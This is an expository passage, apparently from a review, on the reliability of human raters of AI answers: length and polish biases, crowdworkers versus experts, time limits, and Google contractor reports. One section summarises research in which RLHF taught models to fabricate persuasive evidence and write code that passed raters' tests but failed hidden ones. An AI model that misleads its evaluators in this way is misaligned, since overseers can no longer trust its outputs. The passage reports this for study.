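The instructions also changed more than the tone of the answers. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Comparing the crowdworkers with the authors accounts for differences in the number of errors, but not in how hard they were to find. An error may be easier to notice in a short answer, whatever its tone. So the experiment is good evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive answers, but weaker evidence that tone was the reason.

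Across the outputs, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Raters may have scored answers higher for sounding confident. They may also have perceived good answers as more assertive because the answers were good, and refusals are usually both unassertive and unhelpful. Any of these would produce a positive correlation, and Hosking and colleagues do not establish the direction of causation.

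The tone instructions are somewhat useful for this test because the researchers chose them independently of answer quality. Cautious answers scored lowest, and assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. But the instructions also changed length, refusals and accuracy, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to tone alone.

### Two versions of the same answer

Editing a finished answer gives more control than asking a model for a new one, but a language model told only to make an answer longer will often fix typos or improve the formatting too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting the answer twice, first to add the feature, such as extra length, and then to remove it. It compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. If the model fixes typos every time it rewrites, neither version has them, so they don't affect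 the comparison. The correction works as long as the side effects are about the same when adding the feature as when removing it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the study took the majority of three judgments per pair. The vagueness pairs concerned language-processing research, and three of the authors judged them.

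For the other features, the researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. These raters had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed a test for AI tasks. They earned $1 per comparison, about $15 an hour, and had to justify each choice in writing.

The majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. People split about evenly on sycophancy. But they preferred the more structured version roughly 90% of the time, about as often as the reward models in the study did.

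In a sample of the reward models' training data, by contrast, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may go together with expertise or detail that people value, and editing separates jargon from those qualities. The length result likewise suggests that people don't simply like more words, since most majorities preferred the shorter answer when the extra words were padding.

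The raters behind these results probably read more carefully than someone labeling all day, because each could do at most three comparisons per feature and had to explain every choice. They hardly agreed about length. On a measure that gives 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, they averaged 71.9%, while three people flipping coins would average 75%. The overall preference for shorter answers is clear enough, but the label on any single pair is not very reliable.

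The pairs also had no planted errors, so the study measured whether people liked a feature, not whether it would lead them to accept a wrong answer. Even a rater who disliked padding might not have checked any facts.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how length affects judgments of legal work by reversing which document was longer. They had a model write documents at three levels of quality, and the better document was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. They then generated versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones. Twelve attorneys who had already judged the originals compared 300 of these new pairs, and the better document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

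To estimate how much length contributed, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the better document by L points and being shorter hurts it by the same amount, while everything else contributes Q points:

before = 50 + Q + L, after = 50 + Q − L.

Half the drop gives L = 13.3, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original lead over an even split. Yang and colleagues point out that this may not be bias, because the new documents may have contained more useful analysis. They were fresh drafts rather than padded copies, and no one had established that any of them was wrong.

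Researchers can also vary detail and confidence separately in the same experiment, since the two often go together. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) combined two levels of detail with three levels of confidence in an experiment with 304 people. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most, and highly confident ones were less likely to make people reverse their position. So sounding more certain doesn't always make an answer more persuasive. But participants reported how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading one answer, which is a different task from choosing the better of two.

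### A two-by-two test

To test whether a working condition makes raters rely on polish, an organizer can prepare four answers to each question: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. The two wrong answers contain the same planted error, and the polished versions add length, formatting and a confident tone but no useful information.

Raters then compare a correct answer with a wrong one. In half the comparisons the correct answer is the polished one, and in the other half the wrong answer is. The cue effect is the difference in accuracy:

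cue effect = accuracy when the correct answer is polished − accuracy when the wrong answer is polished.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a related test for reward models that uses correct mathematics answers of varying length. Its aim is likewise to keep verbosity alone from making a wrong answer win, not to eliminate every preference for length.

To compare two working conditions, the organizer randomly assigns raters to them and keeps everything else the same, including the questions, the pay and an instruction to put correctness first. Each rater should see a question only once, because seeing a second version would reveal the planted error. The table shows invented results for two time limits.

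| Time limit (invented data) | Accuracy, correct answer polished | Accuracy, wrong answer polished | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 82% | 46% | 36 points |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 72% | 16 points |

In this example, the longer limit made raters much less dependent on polish, reducing the cue effect by 20 percentage points, from 36 to 16. Accuracy rose by 26 points where polish favored the wrong answer, but by only 6 points where it favored the correct one.

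The same results also give estimates of the terms in Xing's formula. Suppose polish adds η to the log-odds of choosing the answer that has it. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer are then βΔ + η when that answer is polished and βΔ − η when the wrong one is. Half the sum of the two log-odds is βΔ, and half the difference is η.

| Time limit (invented data) | Log-odds, correct answer polished | Log-odds, wrong answer polished | βΔ | η |
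|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.52 | −0.16 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 10 minutes | 1.99 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.52 |

Because the questions are the same, Δ is the same in both rows, so β slightly more than doubled. The pull of polish, η, also fell by over a third. The cue effect alone can't separate these two changes, because it would still have fallen from 36 points to 26 if β had risen by the same amount and η had stayed at 0.84.

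The calculation assumes that polish adds nothing to an answer's real quality and sways raters equally whether the polished answer is right or wrong. Two extra sets of pairs help check the results. In the first, both answers are plain and one is wrong, so accuracy shows whether raters can find the error at all. If they score only 50% when given ten minutes, the error may be too hard for them. In the second, both answers are correct and only one is polished, so choosing the polished one is a matter of taste and shouldn't count as a mistake.

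The test needs a fair number of labels because it compares one difference with another. With 400 independent labels for each of the four accuracy figures (1,600 in all), the 20-point result would have a margin of error of about 8 points at the 95% level. With 100 labels for each, the margin would be about 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Labels from the same rater or about the same question are not fully independent, so an organizer should use many raters and many questions, and adjust the margin to account for the repeats.

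## Choosing raters: crowdworkers, skilled generalists and domain experts

An organizer could use the two-by-two test to compare groups of raters as well as time limits. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study of annotation teams, every participant said the biggest decision in managing annotators was choosing them. The teams regarded human experts as the gold standard, but seven participants said limits on money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

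A rater's "expertise" can mean subject knowledge, careful reading or training on the task. A rater with subject knowledge recognizes that 85 °C is wrong for the boiling point of water at the summit of Everest. A careful reader notices that an answer contradicts itself, or that a summary credits one character with something another did. A rater trained on the task knows what the organizer wants, for example that a wrong number matters more than a good explanation. These skills don't always go together, since an excellent copy editor may know no chemistry.

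In Xing's model, knowledge and reading skill both reduce the effort of finding the true difference between two answers, so both should raise β. Training should help raters apply the organizer's criterion instead of their own. Most studies compare groups that differ in more than one of knowledge, reading skill and training, and often in pay and recruitment too.

### Crowdworkers and graduates on planted errors

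Wu and Aji gave the same kind of comparison to crowdworkers and to people with at least a master's degree. Each of their 40 questions had 12 types of answer, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three had factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major) and two had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

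Pairing each type with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers labeled them. Each worker lived in the United States and had completed over 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. They could choose a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. The 20 graduates labeled only 200 of the comparisons, under the same instructions.

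Wu and Aji call the graduates experts, but they deliberately kept the questions easy, so the study is better evidence about careful reading than about subject knowledge.

They reported the results as Elo ratings, which the Elo formula converts into expected win rates. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| First answer | Second answer | First wins, crowdworkers | First wins, graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
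| Correct, long | One minor error, long | 52% | 54% |
| Correct, long | Several minor errors, long | 58% | 69% |
| Correct, long | Several major errors, long | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, long | Correct, short | 67% | 68% |
| Several major errors, long | Correct, short | 58% | 31% |

Crowdworkers penalized cutting a correct answer to half its length more than adding several major errors to it. Their ratings were 1025 for the long answer with major errors and 970 for the short correct one, so they would usually prefer the wrong answer. The graduates would usually prefer the short correct answer, with ratings of 1029 for that answer and 892 for the long one.

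The graduates still preferred longer answers. Across answer types, the long version led the short one by an average of 154 Elo points in the graduates' ratings and 93 in the crowdworkers', although Wu and Aji describe the graduates as the least biased toward longer texts of all their judges. The graduates stood out because they also penalized errors much more. Averaged over both lengths, correct answers led those with major errors by 234 points among graduates and 50 among crowdworkers.

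If length added nothing to quality, Xing's β would be nearly five times as high for the graduates as for the crowdworkers, and η would be higher too. But the scoring criteria included detail, and careful readers may have been more likely to notice the extra detail that came with length. The graduates also favored length more than the crowdworkers did when rating helpfulness separately.

These estimates also suggest that the graduates would need only about a twentieth as many labels as crowdworkers to establish that a correct answer beats one of equal length with major errors, because the number of labels needed falls with the square of β. They could therefore cost up to about 20 times as much per label without raising the total cost. When the wrong answer is long and the correct one is short, more crowd labels don't help.

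The figures for the graduates are rough because each answer type appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. The gap between two of their ratings could easily be off by 100 points, which would move the 31% in the last row to anywhere from 20% to 45%. The graduates also missed minor errors or decided they didn't matter. A correct answer beat one with a single minor error just 54% of the time, little better than the crowdworkers' 52%.

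### Testing raters before hiring them

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed raters to check summaries of science-fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words, a task that depends almost entirely on careful reading. In the qualification test, raters decided whether the story supported a highlighted clause from a summary. The researchers had altered half the clauses by swapping names or adding negations.

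Mechanical Turk workers scored 62%, although all had approval ratings above 90% and the platform's "Master's" status. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience scored 90%. If raters guessed whenever they hadn't found the answer, the crowdworkers found it for about 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%. The freelancers also agreed with one another far more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 for the crowdworkers (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

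The story contained everything a rater needed, so subject knowledge can't explain the gap between the groups. Differences in effort might explain it, since the groups came from different platforms with different working arrangements. Only nine freelancers took the test, and the six who scored at least 85% got the job. If the 90% figure covers only those six, part of the gap comes from selecting the best scorers.

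Both this study and Wu and Aji's screened crowdworkers by their record on the platform, but the screening did not produce careful checking in either study. A high approval rating shows that past clients accepted the work, and those clients may not have checked it closely either.

Self-reported skills may not predict accuracy any better. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to a group, to one specific person or to nobody in particular. Crowdworkers on Prolific who listed skills in "English language" got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Seven local students, most of them chosen for doing well in linguistics classes, got 80.8%, even though they were not native speakers and the crowdworkers were.

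The students' lead over the crowdworkers could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The result for self-declared skills is more useful, because both groups of crowdworkers came from the same platform and did the same task. Hartmann suspects that the crowdworkers who selected "English language" as a skill didn't take it to mean linguistics.

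A test with known answers avoids this problem. Suppose a project asks applicants to judge whether each of 20 statements is correct, with errors planted in some, and accepts anyone who gets at least 17 right. An applicant who is right 90% of the time would have about an 87% chance of passing, compared with about 2% for one who is right 62% of the time. The test should cover the same subjects and kinds of error as the real work, since someone who finds swapped names in a story may not find a wrong dose in medical advice. It also measures only how well applicants do when they are trying to get the job.

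### Subject experts on long answers

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics, law and history. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it. The experts read questions from Reddit, chose between answers written by Reddit users or GPT-3, and explained each choice in a paragraph. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

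The researchers then analyzed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Experts also treated completeness as decisive in 12 explanations, compared with 6 for the crowdworkers. One expert marked down an answer about blood clots for claiming that blood thinners break clots down. They don't, but someone without medical knowledge would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

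This comparison has several weaknesses. The two groups judged different answers to different questions, and WebGPT's answers may have had fewer errors to mention. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality. The crowdworkers could consult documents the system had retrieved, but a claim might be right or wrong for reasons those documents didn't cover. Neither group's judgments were checked against known correct answers, so the counts measure what raters said they considered, not how often they were right.

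The crowdworkers in this study preferred concise answers, whereas Wu and Aji's preferred long ones. Whether raters favor or penalize length may depend on the answers, the instructions or the people, so an organizer can't correct a dataset by assuming that all raters like length and subtracting a standard bonus for it. Raters can judge length, conciseness and the presence of specific details without knowing the subject.

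Ease of understanding was most often the deciding factor for both groups. An expert may not be the best judge of whether a beginner can follow an explanation, so a project may have reason to keep some non-experts even when it can afford to replace them with experts.

### When experts disagree

Experts in Xu and colleagues' study often disagreed with others in their field. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, about 0.5 in physics and biology, and 0.65 in history. The researchers don't regard the disagreement as a failure, because two experts can see the same strengths and weaknesses and weigh them differently.

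Practicing lawyers had similar trouble in the study by Yang and colleagues. The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10, and could skip tasks outside their expertise. They preferred the document written to the higher standard in 66.9% of comparisons. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents. The length-reversal test showed that, despite their subject knowledge, these lawyers were still influenced by length or by whatever the longer drafts contained.

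This is a harder test than telling a right fact from a wrong one, because the documents differed in qualities such as depth and precision, and Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences small.

How well experts agree also depends on what the organizer asks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a larger group of crowdworkers judge 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. The experts' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across 21 questions, with a median of 0.58, higher than the crowdworkers' median. The experts agreed well on whether a reply offered practical advice (0.77) and poorly on whether it showed understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29).

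If a task is vaguely worded, experts may therefore give well-informed judgments about different things. Training could help, but its effect is hard to isolate in these studies. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained annotators reached an agreement of 0.73 on a different measure of supportive communication, but that doesn't show how much the same people would have agreed without training.

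### Expert and crowd labels on the same pairs

Comparing crowdworkers with domain experts is easier when both groups label the same answers. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 people took part.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' label differed from the experts' in 23.6% of these comparisons, counting a tie as a label, and the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Over the whole dataset, the two experts on a comparison disagreed half the time.

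It is tempting to conclude that the experts caught errors the crowdworkers missed in that 9.2%. But there is no answer key, and two pairs of raters would sometimes reach opposite verdicts even if they came from the same group. Suppose that everyone picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently and without ties. Two raters then agree on the better answer in 64% of cases and on the worse one in 4%. When two such pairs are each unanimous, they name opposite winners

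2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

of the time. So a figure of 9.2% doesn't require any difference between experts and crowdworkers.

Jha's other dataset is MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with labels from its own authors and from recruited experts. In comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, close to the rate for experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref.

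There is some evidence that crowdworkers' and experts' preferences differ systematically. Jha had three AI models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. The models might share the crowdworkers' preferences, perhaps because developers trained them on labels from similar people, but Jha could not test this.

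Switching from crowd labels to expert labels left the ranking of MultiPref's six language models unchanged. The models were fairly far apart, so this is less reassuring than it seems. Jha estimates an 86% chance that the same switch would change at least one position in a ranking of ten models, and says a change is almost certain in a ranking of 20. Even a stable ranking doesn't show that a reward model's training labels are right, because the reward model learns from individual comparisons.

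Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why MultiPref's raters disagree in *Diverging Preferences*. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of the comparisons and classified the causes in a sample by hand, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences in how much detail people wanted contributed to disagreement in 38% of the sampled pairs, formatting in 20%, and errors in the answers in only 14%.

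Raters may also have missed other errors, because an error that all four missed would cause no disagreement and so would never have entered the sample. Still, most of the visible disagreement in MultiPref seems to be about taste and unclear requests, which experts can't settle by knowing more.

### Sending hard comparisons to better raters

If experts are too expensive to label everything, an organizer can reserve them for the comparisons that need them. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) suggests automatically sending an item to an expert when less-qualified workers disagree about it.

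*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) offers some support for spending expert money on items where crowdworkers disagree. In its study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, an expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement rose to 96.3% on items where the crowd had been unanimous, so an expert would have added little there.

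Hate speech is mostly visible in the comment itself, though, while a factual error may escape every rater in the crowd, so that no disagreement reveals it. In the earlier example from Xing's model, attentive raters chose the correct answer 77% of the time, and when three of them agree, they are right 97% of the time. Inattentive raters drawn to polish chose the correct answer only 40% of the time. Three inattentive raters will agree in 28% of cases, and more than three-quarters of those unanimous votes will be wrong. Sending only split votes to an expert would leave all of these unanimous errors in the dataset.

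Sending comparisons with split votes to experts may also be a poor use of their time. If two crowdworkers disagree because one likes bullet points, a chemist's vote adds a third opinion about formatting. Split votes can still be useful in training, however. *ResponseRank* used the level of agreement among MultiPref's four raters as a sign of how much better one answer was, which raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

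Routing comparisons by how hard they are to verify makes more sense when correctness is the concern. A project could send medical questions straight to clinicians, and also have experts check a random sample of the comparisons on which the crowd was unanimous, to estimate how often the crowd agrees on a wrong answer. None of these studies tested such a scheme on preference labels. Someone would also first have to recognize which prompts need a specialist, which can be difficult because a question about hiking may require medical knowledge.

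Another option is to divide the work within a single comparison. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) recommends giving each annotator the aspects of a task that take that person little effort relative to the others. A doctor could check the medical claims while a generalist judges whether the explanation is clear. The organizer should keep the two sets of judgments separate, because combined judgments can be hard to interpret. The same paper cites a 2011 study by Bayerl and Paul in which experts agreed with each other about as well as non-experts did, but mixed groups agreed less.

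### Google's rule against skipping

In December 2024, contractors rating Google Gemini's answers for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic lost most of their freedom to skip prompts on unfamiliar subjects. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that earlier guidelines told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. TechCrunch saw internal guidance that told them to stop skipping such prompts.

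Under the new rule, Google's raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. According to Engadget's updated report, they could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google replied that its raters do many kinds of work across its products and give feedback on more than the content of answers.

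It is reasonable to collect partial ratings, because a person who can't check a medical claim can still say whether an answer is confusing or ignores the question. But the parts of a specialist answer that an outsider understands are largely its style, structure and tone. If the organizer treats a partial rating as a verdict on the whole answer, a preference based on surface cues replaces the judgment the rater couldn't make. A note saying that the rater lacked the relevant knowledge would prevent this only if whoever used the ratings took it into account.

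No published experiment measured how the rule changed the ratings, and it is unclear how much the ratings affected Gemini. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a 2025 statement from Google to the Guardian saying that ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, poor ratings would directly distort only Google's measurements of Gemini's performance, although developers use such measurements to decide what to change. Slashdot's summary of a September 2025 Wired report describes internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters to train an automated system for rating answers. Such a system could learn the raters' reliance on style as well as their knowledge.

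GlobalLogic also had a group of "super raters". According to the Wired report, they needed a master's degree or a PhD, and many were writers, teachers or people from creative fields. The Nation (2025) found that they did the same kind of work as the generalists but earned $20 or more an hour, while generalists started at $16. The degree requirement selects educated readers, much like Wu and Aji's graduates, but it doesn't ensure that chemists rate the chemistry questions.

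Other companies have recruited in a similar way. In October 2025, a writer with a postgraduate degree described in The Spinoff how they answered a mass recruitment message and were accepted, based on a CV, into an "advanced generalists program" for rating AI answers. Workers then had to read long rating instructions. Uber had also entered the business by 2026. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four people who had worked on AI training for Uber and Google. They said it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held.

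These reports, along with the hiring of lawyers and doctors through companies such as Mercor, show that AI companies are paying for raters with more education and, in some cases, subject knowledge. The reports contain no accuracy figures, so they don't show whether better-qualified raters catch more errors.

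## Setting the time allowed for each comparison

Even a rater with the right knowledge needs time to use it, and many comparisons get very little. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, logged 32 professional annotators as they compared chatbot replies. The median comparison took 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 seconds for harmlessness. In that time the annotator read a conversation of three to five turns and both replies. These figures exclude pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they may miss time spent looking up a fact in another window.

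Xu and colleagues' subject experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question, about 20 to 40 times as long, but they also had to explain each choice in writing, which can itself take several minutes. When He and colleagues asked their annotators to talk through what they had done, the explanations took about five minutes per comparison on average.

Checking content also tends to take longer than judging style. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters spent more time on qualities such as accuracy and completeness than on those such as clarity and tone. They also gave high ratings faster than low ones, even within the upper part of the scale. If finding fault takes longer than approving, a short time limit may make raters more lenient as well as less accurate, but the study didn't vary the time allowed.

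### Reported limits at Google's contractors

OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a Bloomberg report on documents that gave Google's contract raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, the guidelines told raters to rely on what they knew or on a quick web search, and that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

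In three minutes, a labeler without medical training may be able to find the usual starting dose of lisinopril, but probably can't work out whether the answer should have mentioned kidney disease or other drugs the patient takes.

Raters apparently still faced time pressure in some later work. Futurism reports that one rater told the Guardian she had to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. None of these accounts includes data on how accurate the ratings were. Even accuracy figures wouldn't show how much the deadlines mattered, because the raters in Bloomberg's documents had short deadlines and were also allowed not to check thoroughly.

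### An experiment with limits of three and ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters with a time limit accepted a model's wrong answers on two tasks, before and after the model went through RLHF.

In the reading task, raters saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,900 words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had picked. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 16 minutes, so they had to skim or search.

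In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program correctly solved a problem. They could write their own test inputs and run the code.

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 raters for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. All had passed a training phase that removed careless applicants, including people who simply agreed with the model. Raters earned $3 for each correct reading judgment and $1.50 for each wrong one. For each dataset, they judged the model's outputs for 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

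The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with one trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

In the table, approval is the share of outputs that raters accepted as correct, and the error rate counts both incorrect outputs they accepted and correct outputs they rejected. The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

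| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. RLHF made the outputs more convincing without making them much more accurate.

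Random guessing between the two answers in the reading task would give an error rate of about 50%. The raters' error rate was slightly below that before RLHF but above it after RLHF with the second reward model, so the arguments were probably leading raters toward wrong answers.

The increases were fairly consistent across people. Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the reading raters, depending on the reward model, and for 90% of the programmers. The programming result comes from only ten people and only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

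After RLHF, the outputs were more likely to pass the checks raters could make. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on running tests. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

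### What the time limit contributed

The study shows that a change in the outputs made raters less accurate. It doesn't show that time pressure made them easy to mislead, because every rater had a time limit, and the limit was the same before and after RLHF. Nobody judged the same outputs without a limit, so no one knows how many of the mistakes more time would have prevented.

The timed judgments weren't what trained the models, either. The second reading reward model used judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected by telling people to do their best with no time limit. The resulting model still raised false positives from 41.0% to 65.1%. Perhaps raters with an hour to spare would have caught more of its errors. But removing the time limit from the training labels did not stop the model from learning to argue persuasively for wrong answers. (People without a limit may also decide quickly.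 Wen and colleagues suggest that users who vote on public leaderboards often spend about a minute.)

The time limits may have mattered. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they used an average of 540 of the 600 seconds allowed for the model before RLHF and 558 for the model after it. They might well have used more time with a longer limit, but they wouldn't necessarily have found the error.

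The training signal mattered too. When Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness itself as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the same questions, false positives rose much less.

To measure the effect of time, a study would need to give the same outputs to raters with randomly assigned time limits, such as 3 and 30 minutes. If the false positive rate on the RLHF model's outputs fell sharply at 30 minutes, the short limit would be a large part of the problem. If it stayed near 65%, raters would need help other than more time.

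### Comparing different limits

The reading questions came from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had already tested on people with and without a time limit. Timed readers saw a question with four possible answers, then had 45 seconds to search the passage and choose. They were right 48.2% of the time. Untimed readers, from the same pool of 45 qualified crowdworkers, matched the accepted answer 91.2% of the time. If readers guessed at random whenever they hadn't found the answer, timed readers found it for about 31% of the questions and untimed readers for about 88%.

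Two features of the study make this gap larger than an organizer should expect elsewhere. The question writers earned a bonus when most timed readers got a question wrong and most untimed readers got it right, so they had reason to write questions that defeated skimming. The untimed readers' votes also helped decide which answers counted as correct. A separate check used new readers whose votes didn't affect the answers. The majority of three such readers was right on 93.5% of questions, although a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. Still, the gap is too large to attribute to how the researchers chose the questions and scored the answers.

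Practice also helped. Timed readers had 45 seconds in every round, but their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they became better at searching.

However, adding a minute may barely affect accuracy. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used similar passages and questions with two possible answers. In a pilot, they tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy. If anything, people were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90.

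In this pilot, the researchers introduced the longer limits in later rounds, when the workers also had more practice, so the effects of time and practice can't be separated. All three limits forced people to skim, because a 5,000-word passage takes about 20 minutes to read. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that two minutes may still have been too short. In their main study, most people didn't use the full 90 seconds available. The median was 69 seconds for those who saw only the passage and 57 seconds for those who also saw an argument for each answer.

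Together, the two studies suggest that extra time helps mainly when it makes a fuller check possible. A rater who needs ten minutes to read a document won't gain much when the limit goes from one minute to two, but raising it to fifteen might help a great deal.

Parrish and colleagues also found a small effect of length under the 90-second limit. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of people choosing its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Everyone in that analysis had the same limit, so it doesn't show whether more time would have weakened the effect.

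Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, assigned time limits at random, but for a visual task. Thirty people identified the breeds of dogs in photographs that disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Extra viewing time made less and less difference as the limit grew. A photograph contains everything needed for the judgment, whereas a rater checking a tax rule may have to find the law first, so these results are little help in setting time limits for comparisons that require fact-checking.

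Time pressure isn't always harmful. In earlier research that Lim and colleagues review, students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and worsened under severe pressure. Another study found that a shorter limit reduced distracted browsing during online searches without hurting overall performance. A generous limit may therefore help keep raters on task. None of these experiments had people compare two AI answers under randomly assigned limits, so an effect of time pressure on how much raters rely on length or polish is plausible but unmeasured.

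### Why response times can mislead

Comparing the fast and slow responses in existing data is easier than running an experiment. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) did this in *Interrupting the Chain* with 2,438 judgments of news items by 504 people. The median judgment took 34 seconds. People correctly judged whether an item was real or fake in 67.3% of the faster responses and 74.1% of the slower ones.

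Loth and colleagues describe this difference as exploratory. Each person chose how long to spend, so the slower half probably contains more responses from careful people, who might have done better even with less time. Fatigue could also explain the difference. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30. If people also sped up as they got tired, more of the fast responses would come from late in the session, when accuracy was lower.

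Slower responses can be less accurate because people spend longer on hard questions. Suppose people take 20 seconds on an easy question and get it right 90% of the time, but take 60 seconds on a hard one and get it right 60% of the time. An extra minute might still improve their accuracy on both. Slower responses can also be more accurate because careful people take longer. If all the questions are equally hard, careful people might take 60 seconds and be right 80% of the time, while careless people take 20 seconds and are right 60% of the time. Making the careless people wait might change nothing.

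*Bias in the Loop* (2025) shows how much the measured relationship between time and accuracy can depend on the analysis. Participants checked values that an AI system had suggested from tables. Right and wrong annotations took the same average time, 55 seconds. Across tables, excluding two outliers, longer times went with slightly lower accuracy. But after adjusting for participants' characteristics and experimental conditions, people who spent more time were more accurate and missed fewer of the AI's errors. An organizer could use the same data to argue for a longer time limit, a shorter one, or none.

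A quick choice can also reflect a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* proposes using speed as a sign of preference strength when training reward models. It compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by the same rater, because some people are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. But if a rater quickly picks a polished wrong answer without checking it, the method would treat the mistake as a strong preference.

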